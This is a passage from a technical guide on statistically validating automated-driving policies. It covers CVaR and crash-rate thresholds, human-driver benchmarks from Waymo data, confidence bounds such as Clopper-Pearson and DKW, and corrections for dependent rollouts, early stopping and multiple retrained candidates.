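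An assessor can also use the formula to convert a maximum crash rate into a threshold. For a limit of one crash in 5,000 crossings, the threshold at α = 0.05 is a CVaR of about 3.97, assuming a clean crossing returns 8. A faster policy that returns 9 on a clean crossing could meet this threshold while crashing once in about 4,000 crossings, because its higher return offsets the additional crashes.

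Using the harm cost H removes this problem, since a clean crossing scores zero. High values of H are bad, so its CVaR is the average over the highest share α. If the probability of any harm is at most α, every harmful episode lies inside the tail, and

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(H)=\frac{E[H]}{\alpha}.$$

If the probability of harm is at most 0.05, limiting the CVaR of harm at α = 0.05 is the same as limiting 20 times the mean harm. The CVaR gives information beyond the mean only when α is smaller than the probability of harm.

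The assessor should therefore choose α from the frequency of the harm that the test is meant to control. If one crash in 5,000 crossings is tolerable, α = 0.0002 is a natural choice. The tail then consists entirely of crashes for a policy exactly at the limit and includes some clean crossings for a safer policy. A much larger α mixes the crashes with many clean crossings. A much smaller α hides differences in crash frequency. For example, A and B both have a CVaR of −1000 at α = 0.00001. A tail that small is useful for comparing the severity of crashes, but estimating its CVaR takes far more rollouts.

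### Four ways to justify a limit

The threshold has to come from outside the reward function. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, describe four rationales that ISO 21448 lists for setting acceptance criteria, all of which compare the system's risk with a benchmark. The standard permits other rationales, but the only one they knew of was "effectively no fleet incidents".

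**Positive risk balance** requires an automated vehicle to cause fewer injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025, *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*). Crash statistics provide the benchmark, and the public can easily understand the comparison.

BMW used this rationale for its first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, require

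$$k_s\,\lambda_{x,\text{system}}<\lambda_{x,\text{human}}$$

for each injury level x, where λ is the number of events per hour and k_s is a safety factor greater than 1. The levels are light or worse, severe or worse, and fatal. In their invented example, human drivers cause 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths in a billion hours, so the human rate for severe or worse is 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The framework leaves out collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent. An assessor who does the same has to remove comparable collisions from the human figure.

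One objection to using the average human driver as the standard is that the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. A Streetsblog USA headline (2026) called the human-driver bar "way too low." Regulations also seem to set a higher standard. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) points out that UN Regulation 157 and the EU's rules both compare the system with a "competently and carefully driven" vehicle. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its system with an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict, but it has no crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles people drive while unimpaired and attentive.

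The supporters reply that waiting for a much better system also leads to deaths. Waymo cites modelling by the research organisation RAND in which deploying systems only slightly safer than human drivers early prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This supports a low bar only if the system has been correctly estimated to be slightly safer, and a safety factor gives some protection against an error in that estimate.

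A more serious objection is that a favourable total can hide a transfer of risk. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes over the 271.3 million miles that its driverless fleet had covered by June 2026, and about 93 of these would have injured pedestrians. A hypothetical policy that doubled the pedestrian crashes and halved all the others would have about 650 injury crashes. That is 36% below the human total, but pedestrians would have gained nothing and would not have agreed to the added risk. Waymo's own fleet doesn't fit this example, since Waymo reports 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes. To detect such transfers, an assessor should set separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and vehicle occupants.

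Nolte and colleagues also discuss Philip Koopman and William Widen's argument that safety involves more than net harm. Nolte's group would extend harm to include violations of values such as mobility and legality. A limit on injuries cannot cover all of this, but separate limits for each type of road user at least address how physical harm is distributed.

The **at least as good as existing systems** rule, usually abbreviated to GAMAB from the French, compares a new system with those already in service. It can be much stricter than a human benchmark. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its vehicles and 3.77 for human drivers, so judging a new system against Waymo would make the limit more than five times as strict. But the first system of its kind has no comparable predecessor, and a later one may drive on different roads from those before it. The rule can also exclude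 a system that would improve on human driving but is worse than the market leader. Like a positive risk balance, it is based on overall performance, so it can hide worse results for one group.

**Minimum endogenous mortality** (MEM) starts from the lowest natural death rate of any age group. In the usual railway version, this is the rate for older children, 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, and a new technology may add at most a twentieth of that, 10⁻⁵. The rule has the advantage of protecting individuals, so a gain for passengers cannot offset a loss to pedestrians.

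The MEM limit is difficult to convert into a rate for a vehicle. For someone who rides 300 hours a year, it is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, a third of the Commission's indicative figure. For someone who rides 30 hours, it is ten times as high. A pedestrian may never ride but is still exposed to every automated vehicle on the street, so the limit per vehicle depends on the size of the fleet. MEM covers only deaths, so a policy could meet it while causing many serious injuries.

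**As low as reasonably practicable** (ALARP) requires the developer to keep reducing risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. It can require improvements even from a system that already drives better than people. However, it gives no number to use as a test threshold until someone has estimated the costs and benefits, and the developer usually has the best information about both. It could also allow a high risk to a small group if protecting that group were expensive. An assessor can combine ALARP with a fixed upper limit on risk, so that a policy must meet the limit and the developer must still adopt any reasonable further measure.

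The most workable pass threshold is a positive risk balance with a safety factor and separate limits for each type of road user. It gives numbers that outsiders can check. The ALARP principle (reducing risk to as low as reasonably practicable) can then apply below the threshold.

The benchmark still needs to be chosen carefully. In an example from ISO 21448 that Betschinske and colleagues analyse, an automatic emergency brake must not brake without cause more often than human drivers have rear-end collisions. The human figure is the average distance driven per rear-end collision. This limit is strict because most needless braking causes no collision, but it is also lenient because the brake cannot prevent every rear-end collision that it is supposed to offset.

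### A human benchmark by severity

Waymo publishes human crash rates for the areas where it operates, in a data set that runs to June 2026. The figures below are crashed vehicles per million miles.

| Area | Any injury | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 3.77 | 1.61 | 0.21 |
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.32 | 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.93 | 0.39 |
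| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.23 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 2.32 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 2.77 | 0.22 |

The company has an interest in the comparison, but it builds the benchmarks from state crash records and public mileage data, and outsiders can download the counts.

Road type and location require the first adjustments. Waymo excludes freeway crashes and miles because the comparison covers only its driving on surface streets. It also weights each part of a city by how much its own vehicles drive there, since dense districts generally have higher crash rates. Crash rates also differ between cities. If a developer operating only in Phoenix used the figure for all areas with a safety factor of 2, the limit would be 1.89 injury crashes per million miles. Human drivers in Phoenix have a rate of 1.95, so there would be almost no safety margin.

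Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but these adjustments can't correct for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. None of the cities has much snow, so the figures provide little evidence about winter driving elsewhere.

Drivers also fail to report many crashes to the police. Waymo uses the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Dividing the reported rate by 0.68 raises it by 47%, so the figure of 3.77 corresponds to about 2.56 reported crashes. Waymo doesn't apply this correction to the airbag or serious-injury rates.

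A simulator records every crash, so the corrected rate is the fairer comparison. But the correction loosens the limit. Waymo acknowledges that the correction's uncertainty is hard to calculate and that reporting may differ between places, so an assessor can run the calculation with both 2.56 and 3.77 to see whether the verdict changes. Crashes with only property damage make a worse benchmark. Waymo's page gives their unreported share as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another, so correcting for it would multiply the reported rate by 2.5 or 3.3.

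At the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American body, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) instead left the human crash rate as reported. For *Rise of the machines*, they read descriptions of automated vehicles' crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They classed 22% of the 736 crashes as certainly or possibly reportable. Smart Cities Dive gives the resulting rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for driverless Waymo vehicles and 4.06 for human drivers. These rates include crashes without injuries, so they cannot replace the injury rates in the table.

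The crash rate used for comparison should also be counted per vehicle, because a test of one policy counts every crash that its vehicle is in. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles, which is 1.9 crashes but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

Empty vehicles create another mismatch, since they have nobody inside to injure. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found an injury in 28.1% of a sample of automated-vehicle crashes and 65.6% of comparable human-driven ones. Among automated vehicles with someone inside, the share was 43.8%, so empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injury crashes. In simulation, the assessor can avoid the mismatch by placing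 a passenger in every vehicle.

### From a rate per mile to a probability per episode

If r is the tolerable rate per mile and an episode covers m miles, the tolerable probability per episode is

$$p_{\max}=r\,m .$$

This is accurate as long as the product is small. For 5-mile trips and a safety factor of 2, the benchmark for all areas allows 1.885 injury crashes per million miles, or 9.4 × 10⁻⁶ per trip.

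Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because its fleet has not driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. The Commission's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour can serve instead. At an average of 20 miles per hour, it equals 0.005 deaths per million miles. This figure is already a limit, so the table includes no further safety factor.

| Outcome | Limit per million miles | Limit per 5-mile trip |
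|---|---|---|
| Any injury or death | 1.885 | 1 in 106,000 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.105 | 1 in 1.9 million |
| Death | 0.005 | 1 in 40 million |

Each row includes the more severe outcomes below it. *Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (Myers and Saigol, 2020) recommends this form because otherwise a policy close to the limit for minor injuries could pass by causing serious ones instead.

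The same limits can produce a threshold for the CVaR of the harm cost. Use the earlier weights of 1 for a minor injury, 20 for a serious one and 200 for a death, and assume one injured person per crash. A policy exactly at all three limits has a mean harm cost of

$$1.78\times 1+0.10\times 20+0.005\times 200=4.78$$

per million miles, or 2.39 × 10⁻⁵ per trip. With α = 10⁻⁵, just above the tolerable frequency of injury, the threshold is a CVaR of at most 2.39. No part of this threshold depends on the reward that trained the policy.

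But a policy whose only injuries were fatal could meet it with 0.024 deaths per million miles, almost five times the limit for deaths. The three exceedance limits should therefore be used to judge frequency. A CVaR limit is a useful addition because it reflects how many people a crash injures, whereas an exceedance probability counts the crash only once.

### Dividing the risk among scenarios

Many tests cover one kind of situation at a time, so the assessor has to divide the tolerable rate for whole trips among them. If a scenario receives a share s of the rate r and occurs e times per mile, the limit for each occurrence is

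$$p_{\max}=\frac{s\,r}{e}.$$

Crash statistics offer a starting point for the shares. In Waymo's benchmark, collisions between vehicles at intersections make up about 40% of human injury crashes. Suppose a quarter of these happen at blind junctions, which gives such junctions a share of 10%. If a 5-mile trip has four of them, they occur 0.8 times per mile, and the limit for any injury is

$$\frac{0.1\times 1.885\times 10^{-6}}{0.8}\approx 2.4\times 10^{-7},$$

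or one in 4.2 million crossings. For serious injury or death it is one in 76 million.

The criterion of one crash in 5,000 crossings, invented earlier for this junction, is far too lax. If a third of the crashes caused an injury, it would allow about 280 times as many injuries as the limit given by the human benchmark with a safety factor of 2. Even policy A would cause about 140 times as many injuries as that limit allows.

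Shares based on human crashes may not suit an automated vehicle. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. A developer may therefore want to give such turns a smaller share and another scenario a larger one. This is acceptable if the shares still add up to one, the limits for each type of road user still hold, and the developer sets the shares before testing.

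Myers and Saigol also divide a tolerable rate by exposure, but they apply the full rate to each scenario. With 200 scenarios, a policy that just met every limit could reach 200 times the tolerable rate overall. Splitting a single total rate across the scenarios avoids this.

They also argue that some situations should have a budget of zero. They would fail a system for any collision that occurs while all other road users are behaving reasonably. This rule prevents a policy from using its budget on crashes that any competent driver would avoid.

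A limit of one injury in millions of crossings is hard to test directly. Werling and colleagues break such a budget into a chain of smaller probabilities:

$$\lambda_{\text{injury}}=\lambda_{\text{scenario}}\;p_{\text{behaviour}}\;p_{\text{collision}}\;p_{\text{injury}} .$$

Suppose a hidden car arrives at a dangerous moment on one crossing in 50. If the policy fails to give way, there is a 30% chance of a collision, and a third of collisions injure someone. The policy may then fail to give way in at most

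$$\frac{2.36\times10^{-7}}{0.02\times 0.3\times 0.333}\approx 1.2\times 10^{-4}$$

of these encounters, or about one in 8,500. An assessor can test that rate with far fewer rollouts, but has to justify the other three numbers with traffic data, crash simulations and injury statistics.

Werling and colleagues warn that the simple product can be wrong when several of its factors depend on the same condition. At the blind junction, a fast-approaching car makes the policy more likely to misjudge the gap, a collision harder to avoid and an injury more likely, so multiplying the three averages would underestimate the risk. The assessor can divide the scenario into speed ranges and calculate the product within each, or use the worst-case value of every factor.

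If the policy cannot meet its budget, the developer can also remove blind junctions from the operational design domain. The human benchmark then has to change, because people crash less often on the easier roads that remain.

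## Running the policy and deciding pass or fail

With a statistic and a threshold chosen, the assessor can run the policy. Luck affects any finite set of rollouts, so the verdict needs a margin for it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze the policy. Its weights, its backup manoeuvre and any check on its actions stay the same until the test ends.
2. Write down the scenario distribution (how often each kind of road, traffic and weather occurs), the statistic, the threshold, the error probability δ and the number of rollouts.
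3. Draw every rollout independently from that distribution, with fresh random seeds instead of situations that the policy met in training.
4. Compute a confidence bound on the statistic. This is a deliberately pessimistic estimate, which is at least as bad as the true value with a probability of 1 − δ or more.
5. Pass the policy only if the bound meets the threshold.

Vincent, Feldman and Schwager (2023), in *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts*, proved that a test of this kind passes an unacceptable policy with probability at most δ. A policy that misses the threshold can pass only when its bound is better than its true value, which happens with probability at most δ. The proof uses only the list of scores, so the guarantee does not depend on the network's size. The guarantee requires the simulated traffic to match the traffic on the road and the rollouts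 to be independent.

### Why the estimate alone is not enough

Suppose again that the criterion is one crash in 5,000 crossings. This is far too lax for a real junction, but it keeps the numbers small. Policy B crashes once in 1,000 crossings, so it should fail. If the assessor runs it 1,000 times, it has a 37% chance of finishing without a crash. The estimated crash rate would then be zero, and a test that compared this estimate with the criterion would pass B.

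More rollouts would show that B is worse than the limit, but the estimate for a policy only slightly worse than the limit would still fall within it about half the time. In *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) estimated return distributions directly from 40 rollouts of simulated robot arms, and those estimates were also too optimistic about half the time.

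### Counting crashes

The most useful bound for rare crashes treats every rollout as either a crash or a clean run. Clopper and Pearson published it in 1934. If a policy crashes k times in n rollouts, their upper bound is the highest crash probability at which a count of k or fewer would still have a probability of at least δ:

$$\bar q=\max\{q:\ P(\text{at most } k \text{ crashes in } n \text{ runs}\mid q)\ge\delta\}.$$

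When there are no crashes, this becomes simple. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − q)ⁿ, and setting it equal to δ gives

$$\bar q=1-\delta^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

At δ = 0.05 the bound is about 3/n. To show that a policy crashes at most once in 5,000 crossings, the assessor therefore needs about 15,000 crossings without a crash.

A plan that allows some crashes needs more crossings, but it gives a good policy a better chance of passing. The table shows this for policy A, which crashes once in 10,000 crossings, half the rate the criterion allows. Every plan in the table has a 5% chance of passing a policy whose crash rate is just over the limit.

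| Crashes allowed | Crossings needed | Chance that policy A passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 31% |
| 3 | 38,800 | 46% |
| 10 | 84,800 | 77% |

The last column also matters to the public, because it affects what share of the policies that pass are unacceptable. That share can be far higher than δ. Suppose developers submit 100 policies, 90 just over the limit and ten as safe as A. Under the zero-crash plan, about 4.5 of the unacceptable policies and 2.2 of the good ones pass, so two-thirds of those that pass are unacceptable. Under the ten-crash plan, the share is 37%.

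### The worst of N runs

Akella and colleagues start with the worst of N independent runs. The chance that all N runs miss the worst fraction α of possible runs is (1 − α)ᴺ, which is no more than δ if N is at least ln δ / ln(1 − α). With α and δ both set to 0.05, 59 runs are enough. The assessor can then be 95% confident that at most 5% of possible runs are worse than the worst one seen.

This gives a lower bound on the VaR and is another form of the zero-crash calculation. Vincent and colleagues (2023) use a more general version that needn't rely on the single worst run. With 1,000 rollouts and α = 0.05, the 39th-lowest return is a lower bound on the VaR with 95% confidence. An estimate that made no allowance for chance would use the 50th-lowest return.

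Unlike either VaR bound, a CVaR bound has to limit how bad the remaining 5% of returns can be, and no number of rollouts can supply that limit. Suppose one crossing in a million had a return of −1,000,000,000. A test of 10,000 crossings would miss such a crossing 99% of the time, yet these rare crossings alone would lower the CVaR at α = 0.05 by about 20,000. The assessor therefore has to know a worst possible return, g_min, before testing.

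For the two invented policies, g_min is −1000. For a harm cost, the assessor could calculate the highest possible value from the most people who could be on the scene, including those on a full bus. If no natural limit exists, Vincent and colleagues suggest capping the score, although a cap treats every disaster beyond it as equally bad. *Concentration bounds for empirical conditional value-at-risk* (2018) instead assumes that extreme outcomes become rarer at a known rate. The assessor would then have to justify that rate for crashes that nobody has seen.

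### Policy A and the DKW band

The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality covers the whole return distribution at once. Let F̂(g) be the share of rollouts that returned g or less. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true distribution function satisfies

$$F(g)\le \hat F(g)+\varepsilon\quad\text{for every } g,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

This holds for δ up to 0.5. The upper edge of the band describes the worst distribution that is still consistent with the rollouts. To get from there to a CVaR bound, the assessor moves a share ε of the episodes to the worst possible return and averages the tail again:

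$$\underline{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha=\frac1\alpha\left[\varepsilon\,g_{\min}+\int_0^{\alpha-\varepsilon}\hat F^{-1}(u)\,du\right].$$

Thomas and Learned-Miller published an equivalent bound in 2019. The formula needs ε to be no greater than α.

Now let the requirement be a CVaR of at least 0 at α = 0.05, with δ = 0.05, and suppose that policy A crashes once in 10,000 runs. Then ε is about 0.0122. The assessor has to treat 1.22% of crossings as crashes in addition to the 0.01% that really were, and the bound is

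$$\frac{0.01234\times(-1000)+0.03766\times 8}{0.05}\approx-241 .$$

Policy A fails by a wide margin, although its true CVaR is 5.98. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) uses a two-sided band, which also limits how far the truth can lie in the other direction. A safety test doesn't need that second limit, and including it would lower the bound to about −268. The worst possible return affects the bound much more than the choice of band does. If the assessor could guarantee only that no crossing returns less than −10,000, the one-sided bound would be about −2,444.

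If A kept crashing once in 10,000 runs, it would need about 17 million runs to pass this way. It would need 9.5 million even if it never crashed.

### Why counting needs so few runs

Counting crashes tests the same requirement with far fewer runs. For A, a CVaR of at least 0 means at most about one crash in 2,500 crossings. By the Clopper-Pearson bound, about 7,550 runs without a crash are enough to show this. The DKW band needs roughly 1,260 times as many runs, also without a crash.

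The difference comes from the width of the band. The DKW inequality adds the same ε at every return level, and ε must be large enough for the middle of the distribution, where estimates vary most. In 10,000 runs, the share that fall below the median typically varies by about half a percentage point, while the share that crash varies by about a hundredth of a point if the true rate is one in 10,000. The band is more than a hundred times as wide as the usual sampling error in the crash rate.

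As the number of runs n grows, the DKW margin shrinks as 1/√n, while the bound from a clean record shrinks as 1/n. To show that the crash probability is below p, counting crashes requires about ln(1/δ)/p crash-free runs, and the DKW band requires about ln(1/δ)/(2p²). The band therefore needs 1/(2p) times as many runs, which is five times as many at p = 0.1 and makes it a poor choice at the much lower crash rates that matter in driving.

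One might suspect that counting benefits from knowing that A has only two possible returns. Akella and colleagues' CVaR bound shows that this isn't the reason. It needs only the worst return seen, w, and the worst return possible:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\ \ge\ w-\frac{\varepsilon_N}{\alpha}\,(w-g_{\min}),\qquad \varepsilon_N=1-\delta^{1/N}.$$

This is their result rewritten for returns, assuming ε_N is at most α. With w = 8 and no crashes, the bound also requires about 7,550 runs. But after a single crash, w is −1000, and the bound guarantees only that the CVaR is at least −1000.

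A fixed level solves this problem. Before testing, the assessor chooses a return g₀, counts the runs below it, and computes the Clopper-Pearson bound q̄ on their probability. Treating all of them as the worst possible case gives

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\ \ge\ \frac{\bar q\,g_{\min}+(\alpha-\bar q)\,g_0}{\alpha}.$$

For A, with g₀ = 8 and one crash in 10,000 runs, q̄ is 0.00047 and the bound is −1.6. A still narrowly fails, but it would pass with one crash in about 11,950 runs. The plan with 7,550 runs and no crashes allowed gives A a 47% chance of passing, so an assessor who wants good policies to pass should plan for more runs.

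This method loses information when the bad outcomes differ greatly, because it scores a scrape the same as the worst possible crash. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) gives a bound that takes severity into account. Its margin depends on the CVaR of the loss rather than the full range of losses, and the CVaR is small when crashes are rare. The unknown CVaR appears on both sides of the formula, so the assessor has to solve for it. By a rough calculation, A would need about 43,000 runs at its true crash frequency, which is several times more than counting requires but far fewer than 17 million.

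### Tighter bounds and tests of coverage

Clopper and Pearson's bound is slightly too conservative because crash counts are whole numbers. In 2024, Vincent and colleagues recommended a version that adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes, which makes the error probability exactly δ. After n runs without a crash, its upper bound on the crash probability averages about 2/n instead of 3/n.

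This version is poorly suited to safety verdicts. Two assessors with the same rollouts could draw different random numbers and reach different verdicts. If no rollout crashes, one draw in 20 at δ = 0.05 gives an upper bound of exactly zero, which implies that crashes are impossible. The long-run error rate is correct, but no regulator could defend a bound of zero.

For whole distributions, they replaced the DKW margin with an exact one based on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the observed and true distribution functions. The exact margin is always smaller. The difference is noticeable for a few dozen rollouts but negligible for policy A's 10,000.

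Experiments suggest that the bounds hold as often as they should. In 2023, Vincent and colleagues tested them on three simulated robots, using 10,000 rollouts of each to approximate the true values. They then computed each bound 1,000 times from fresh batches of 100 rollouts, with δ = 0.2. The bounds on the mean, VaR, CVaR and failure probability all held at least 80% of the time. Those on VaR and failure probability were close to the true values, while those on the mean and CVaR were rather loose.

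They also tried the pass test itself on 20 policies for a four-legged robot, using ten rollouts per test and repeating each test 1,000 times. Policies that did not meet the requirement passed less than 20% of the time, as the theory predicts.

The 2024 experiments used five tasks for simulated arms, with 100 bounds per task, 40 rollouts per bound and a target coverage of 95%. The bounds held in 90% to 97% of cases. If the true coverage were 95%, about 3% of batches of 100 bounds would score 90% or lower by chance. There were ten batches, so the lowest figure is not strong evidence of a problem. Akella and colleagues computed bounds from 149 runs of a three-robot system and did this 50 times. All 50 bounds held, but 50 repeats are too few to distinguish 95% coverage from 99%.

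None of these experiments involved events as rare as road crashes. For such rare events, the assessor has to rely on the proofs and their assumptions. A test on a real robot arm shows how much the results depend on the scenario distribution. Vincent and colleagues ran a policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink. It succeeded in 38 of 50 attempts when no other red object was in view, and in 4 of 50 when one was. The 95% lower bounds on its success rate were 64% and 3.5%, respectively.

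### From crossings to road deaths

The limits for whole trips in the previous section are much stricter than one crash in 5,000 crossings. The next table shows how much event-free driving would demonstrate that a policy meets each limit at δ = 0.05.

| Outcome | Limit per million miles | Event-free miles | Event-free 5-mile trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury or death | 1.885 | 1.6 million | 318,000 |
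| Serious injury or death | 0.105 | 28.5 million | 5.7 million |
| Death | 0.005 | 599 million | 120 million |

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, made this argument famous. Kalra and Paddock calculated that automated vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than the American average of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would have needed 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet, the forerunner of Waymo's, then had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode.

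Estimating a death rate takes even more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would have to record about 96 deaths to estimate the rate to within 20%, which would take 8.8 billion miles if the fleet had the same death rate as human drivers. They concluded that developers could not prove safety before release by test driving alone and would need other methods as well.

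*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the models from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The criticism is correct. After one death, the normal approximation gives a 95% upper limit of about 2.6 deaths, but the exact limit is 4.7. By the exact method, a fleet with one death would have to drive about 435 million miles to meet the human benchmark. The criticism does not affect the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the exact formula for zero failures.

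Fleets have since grown much larger, and Waymo's 270 million driverless miles almost equal Kalra and Paddock's figure. Waymo's data still can't be compared directly with their benchmark, because Waymo leaves out freeways and counts deaths together with serious injuries.

The mileage is already informative for that combined category. Waymo reports 95% fewer such crashes than human drivers would have had, which implies about three crashes where the benchmark predicts 57. The exact upper bound for three events is 7.75, or 0.029 per million miles, well below the limit of 0.105. The count may be incomplete because Waymo classifies a case as unknown if it cannot get the police report in time, but the fleet could have had up to 19 of these crashes and still met the limit.

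Testing against the limit for deaths would take more than twice this mileage, even with no deaths. The record is also weak evidence about other places because, as analysts cited by Quartz (2026) have pointed out, the vehicles drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. The evidence came after release, and Waymo calls the mileage "retrospective validation" and uses a separate method to judge whether its system is ready. For a new policy, most of the evidence has to come from simulation, where the assessor can also sample crashes more often than they occur in real driving.

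### Episodes that are not independent

All the calculations so far assume that each rollout is an independent draw. Suppose instead that the assessor has 50 recorded traffic situations and runs 300 crossings in each, with small random changes. The resulting 15,000 crossings would be enough for the zero-crash plan if they were independent.

Suppose also that the policy crashes on 5% of crossings when the sun is low, which happens in 1% of situations. The overall rate is one crash in 2,000 crossings, two and a half times the limit. With 15,000 independent crossings, the policy would have a 0.06% chance of passing. But there is a 60% chance that none of the 50 situations has low sun, in which case the policy passes. The true error probability is therefore at least twelve times the stated 5%.

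The best remedy is to draw a new situation for each rollout. If this is impossible, the assessor can treat each situation as a single observation. Fifty situations without a crash then give only a weak but valid bound: crashes occur in at most 5.8% of situations. Road data need the same care, because cars running the same software can all make the same mistake on the same foggy morning.

Conditions may also change during a test. Vincent and colleagues give the example of lighting that changes between rollouts as the sun sets. The early and late rollouts then come from different distributions, and their average may not describe either one.

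### Stopping when the result looks good

An assessor who extends the test after a failure raises the chance of a false pass. Suppose a policy just over the limit fails a test of 15,000 crossings with no crashes allowed. The assessor extends the test to 23,700 crossings with one crash allowed, then to 31,500 with two, then to 38,800 with three. Each plan alone would have a 5% chance of a false pass, but the combined chance is about 11%, and further extensions would raise it again.

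The simplest remedy is to fix the number of rollouts beforehand. If the assessor wants four chances to stop, each can use a quarter of δ. Passing at the first chance then requires about 21,900 crash-free crossings instead of 15,000. Vincent and colleagues also recommend confidence sequences, series of bounds that all hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ, however long the test runs. Stopping early to fail a policy is harmless, since it cannot produce a false pass.

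### Picking among retrained versions

Developers rarely submit only one policy. They retrain after a failure and try again, and every attempt is another chance to be lucky. If 20 candidates are all just over the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64 .$$

In 2023, Vincent and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a simulated robot hand that had to turn an egg of uncertain weight and friction. They generated 20 plans, ran each 30 times and chose the one with the best VaR bound, with δ = 0.2. Over 500 repetitions, the uncorrected bound for the chosen plan held less often than the intended 80% of the time, while a corrected bound met that target.

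The correction, named after Šidák, gives each of m candidates the smaller error probability

$$\bar\delta=1-(1-\delta)^{1/m}.$$

For 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, this is 0.00256, so each candidate needs about 29,800 crash-free crossings instead of 15,000. If all the candidates face the same simulated situations, their results are no longer independent, so the assessor should use δ/m, which is 0.0025.

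Correcting for 20 times as many candidates only doubles the number of rollouts. A developer might still object that version 20 is a real improvement and should not be penalised for the faults of the other 19. The developer can avoid the correction by choosing a favourite in private tests and submitting only that version for a single official test on fresh rollouts. If it fails and the developer submits another, both attempts count towards the correction.

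When nobody knows how many attempts there will be, the assessor can allow δ/2 for the first, δ/4 for the second, and so on, which keeps the total from exceeding δ. The tenth attempt would need about 49,600 crash-free crossings. The assessor should also draw new situations each time, because a developer who has seen the crashes will train on them.

Testing one policy against several limits requires no such correction. If a policy must meet separate limits for pedestrians, cyclists and occupants but doesn't meet the one for cyclists, it can pass overall only by passing the cyclist test by luck, which has probability at most δ. Extra limits do make a good policy more likely to fail at least one test, so they require more rollouts.

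### What carries over to a new version

Retraining changes the weights and so creates a new policy. If the vehicle and its operating domain stay the same, the assessor can reuse the scenario distribution, the thresholds, the injury model and the evidence that the simulator is realistic. The assessor can also rerun the situations in which the old policy crashed. But a developer can fix those few cases without making the policy any safer elsewhere, so passing them doesn't replace a new test.

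The old crash count applies to the new version only under an extra assumption. If the new version's crash probability is at most s higher than the old one's, the old upper bound plus s is valid for the new version. Vincent and colleagues derive this kind of allowance for a mismatch between simulation and reality, and the same mathematics works for two versions of a policy. *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) likewise bounds the CVaR of one quantity from samples of another when the difference between their distributions has a known limit.

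The value of s is hard to justify. Suppose the old version completed 30,000 crossings without a crash, which gives a bound of one in 10,000. To meet the limit of one in 5,000, s must be no more than one in 10,000. The assessor could run both versions through the same situations and measure the share in which they drive differently, since their crash probabilities cannot differ by more than that share. But showing that the share is below one in 10,000 takes another 30,000 crossings in which the versions never differ, twice as many as a direct test of the new version. The assumption saves work only when the developer can show by analysis that the change has almost no effect in the tested conditions, for example because the new code runs only in car parks.

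The assessor can reuse an old rollout's score unchanged if the new network, given the recorded observations, picks the same action at every step, because the rollout would have gone the same way. The assessor reruns only the other rollouts. This could save a lot of simulation for a policy like Hoel and colleagues' truck, which chooses among three actions once a second. It saves almost nothing for a retrained network that outputs exact steering angles, because nearly every output will change slightly. Reuse also requires that the developer did not use the old rollouts to train or choose the new version.

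## Estimating rare crashes in simulation

At the blind junction, the human benchmark with a safety factor of 2 allows one injury in about 4.2 million crossings. To show by counting that a policy meets this limit, the assessor needs about 12.7 million simulated crossings without an injury. Counting is slow even in a very simple simulator. The experiments for *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) took about 800 million simulated junction crossings over three weeks to produce some 5,000 failures, or roughly one in 160,000 crossings.

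In simulation, the assessor can make dangerous situations far more common than they are on the road, then correct the result for the difference. In good conditions, a few tens of thousands of runs are enough to estimate a crash rate of one in a million. However, the estimate applies to the simulated traffic, so its accuracy for real roads depends on how closely that traffic matches real traffic.

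### The probability to estimate

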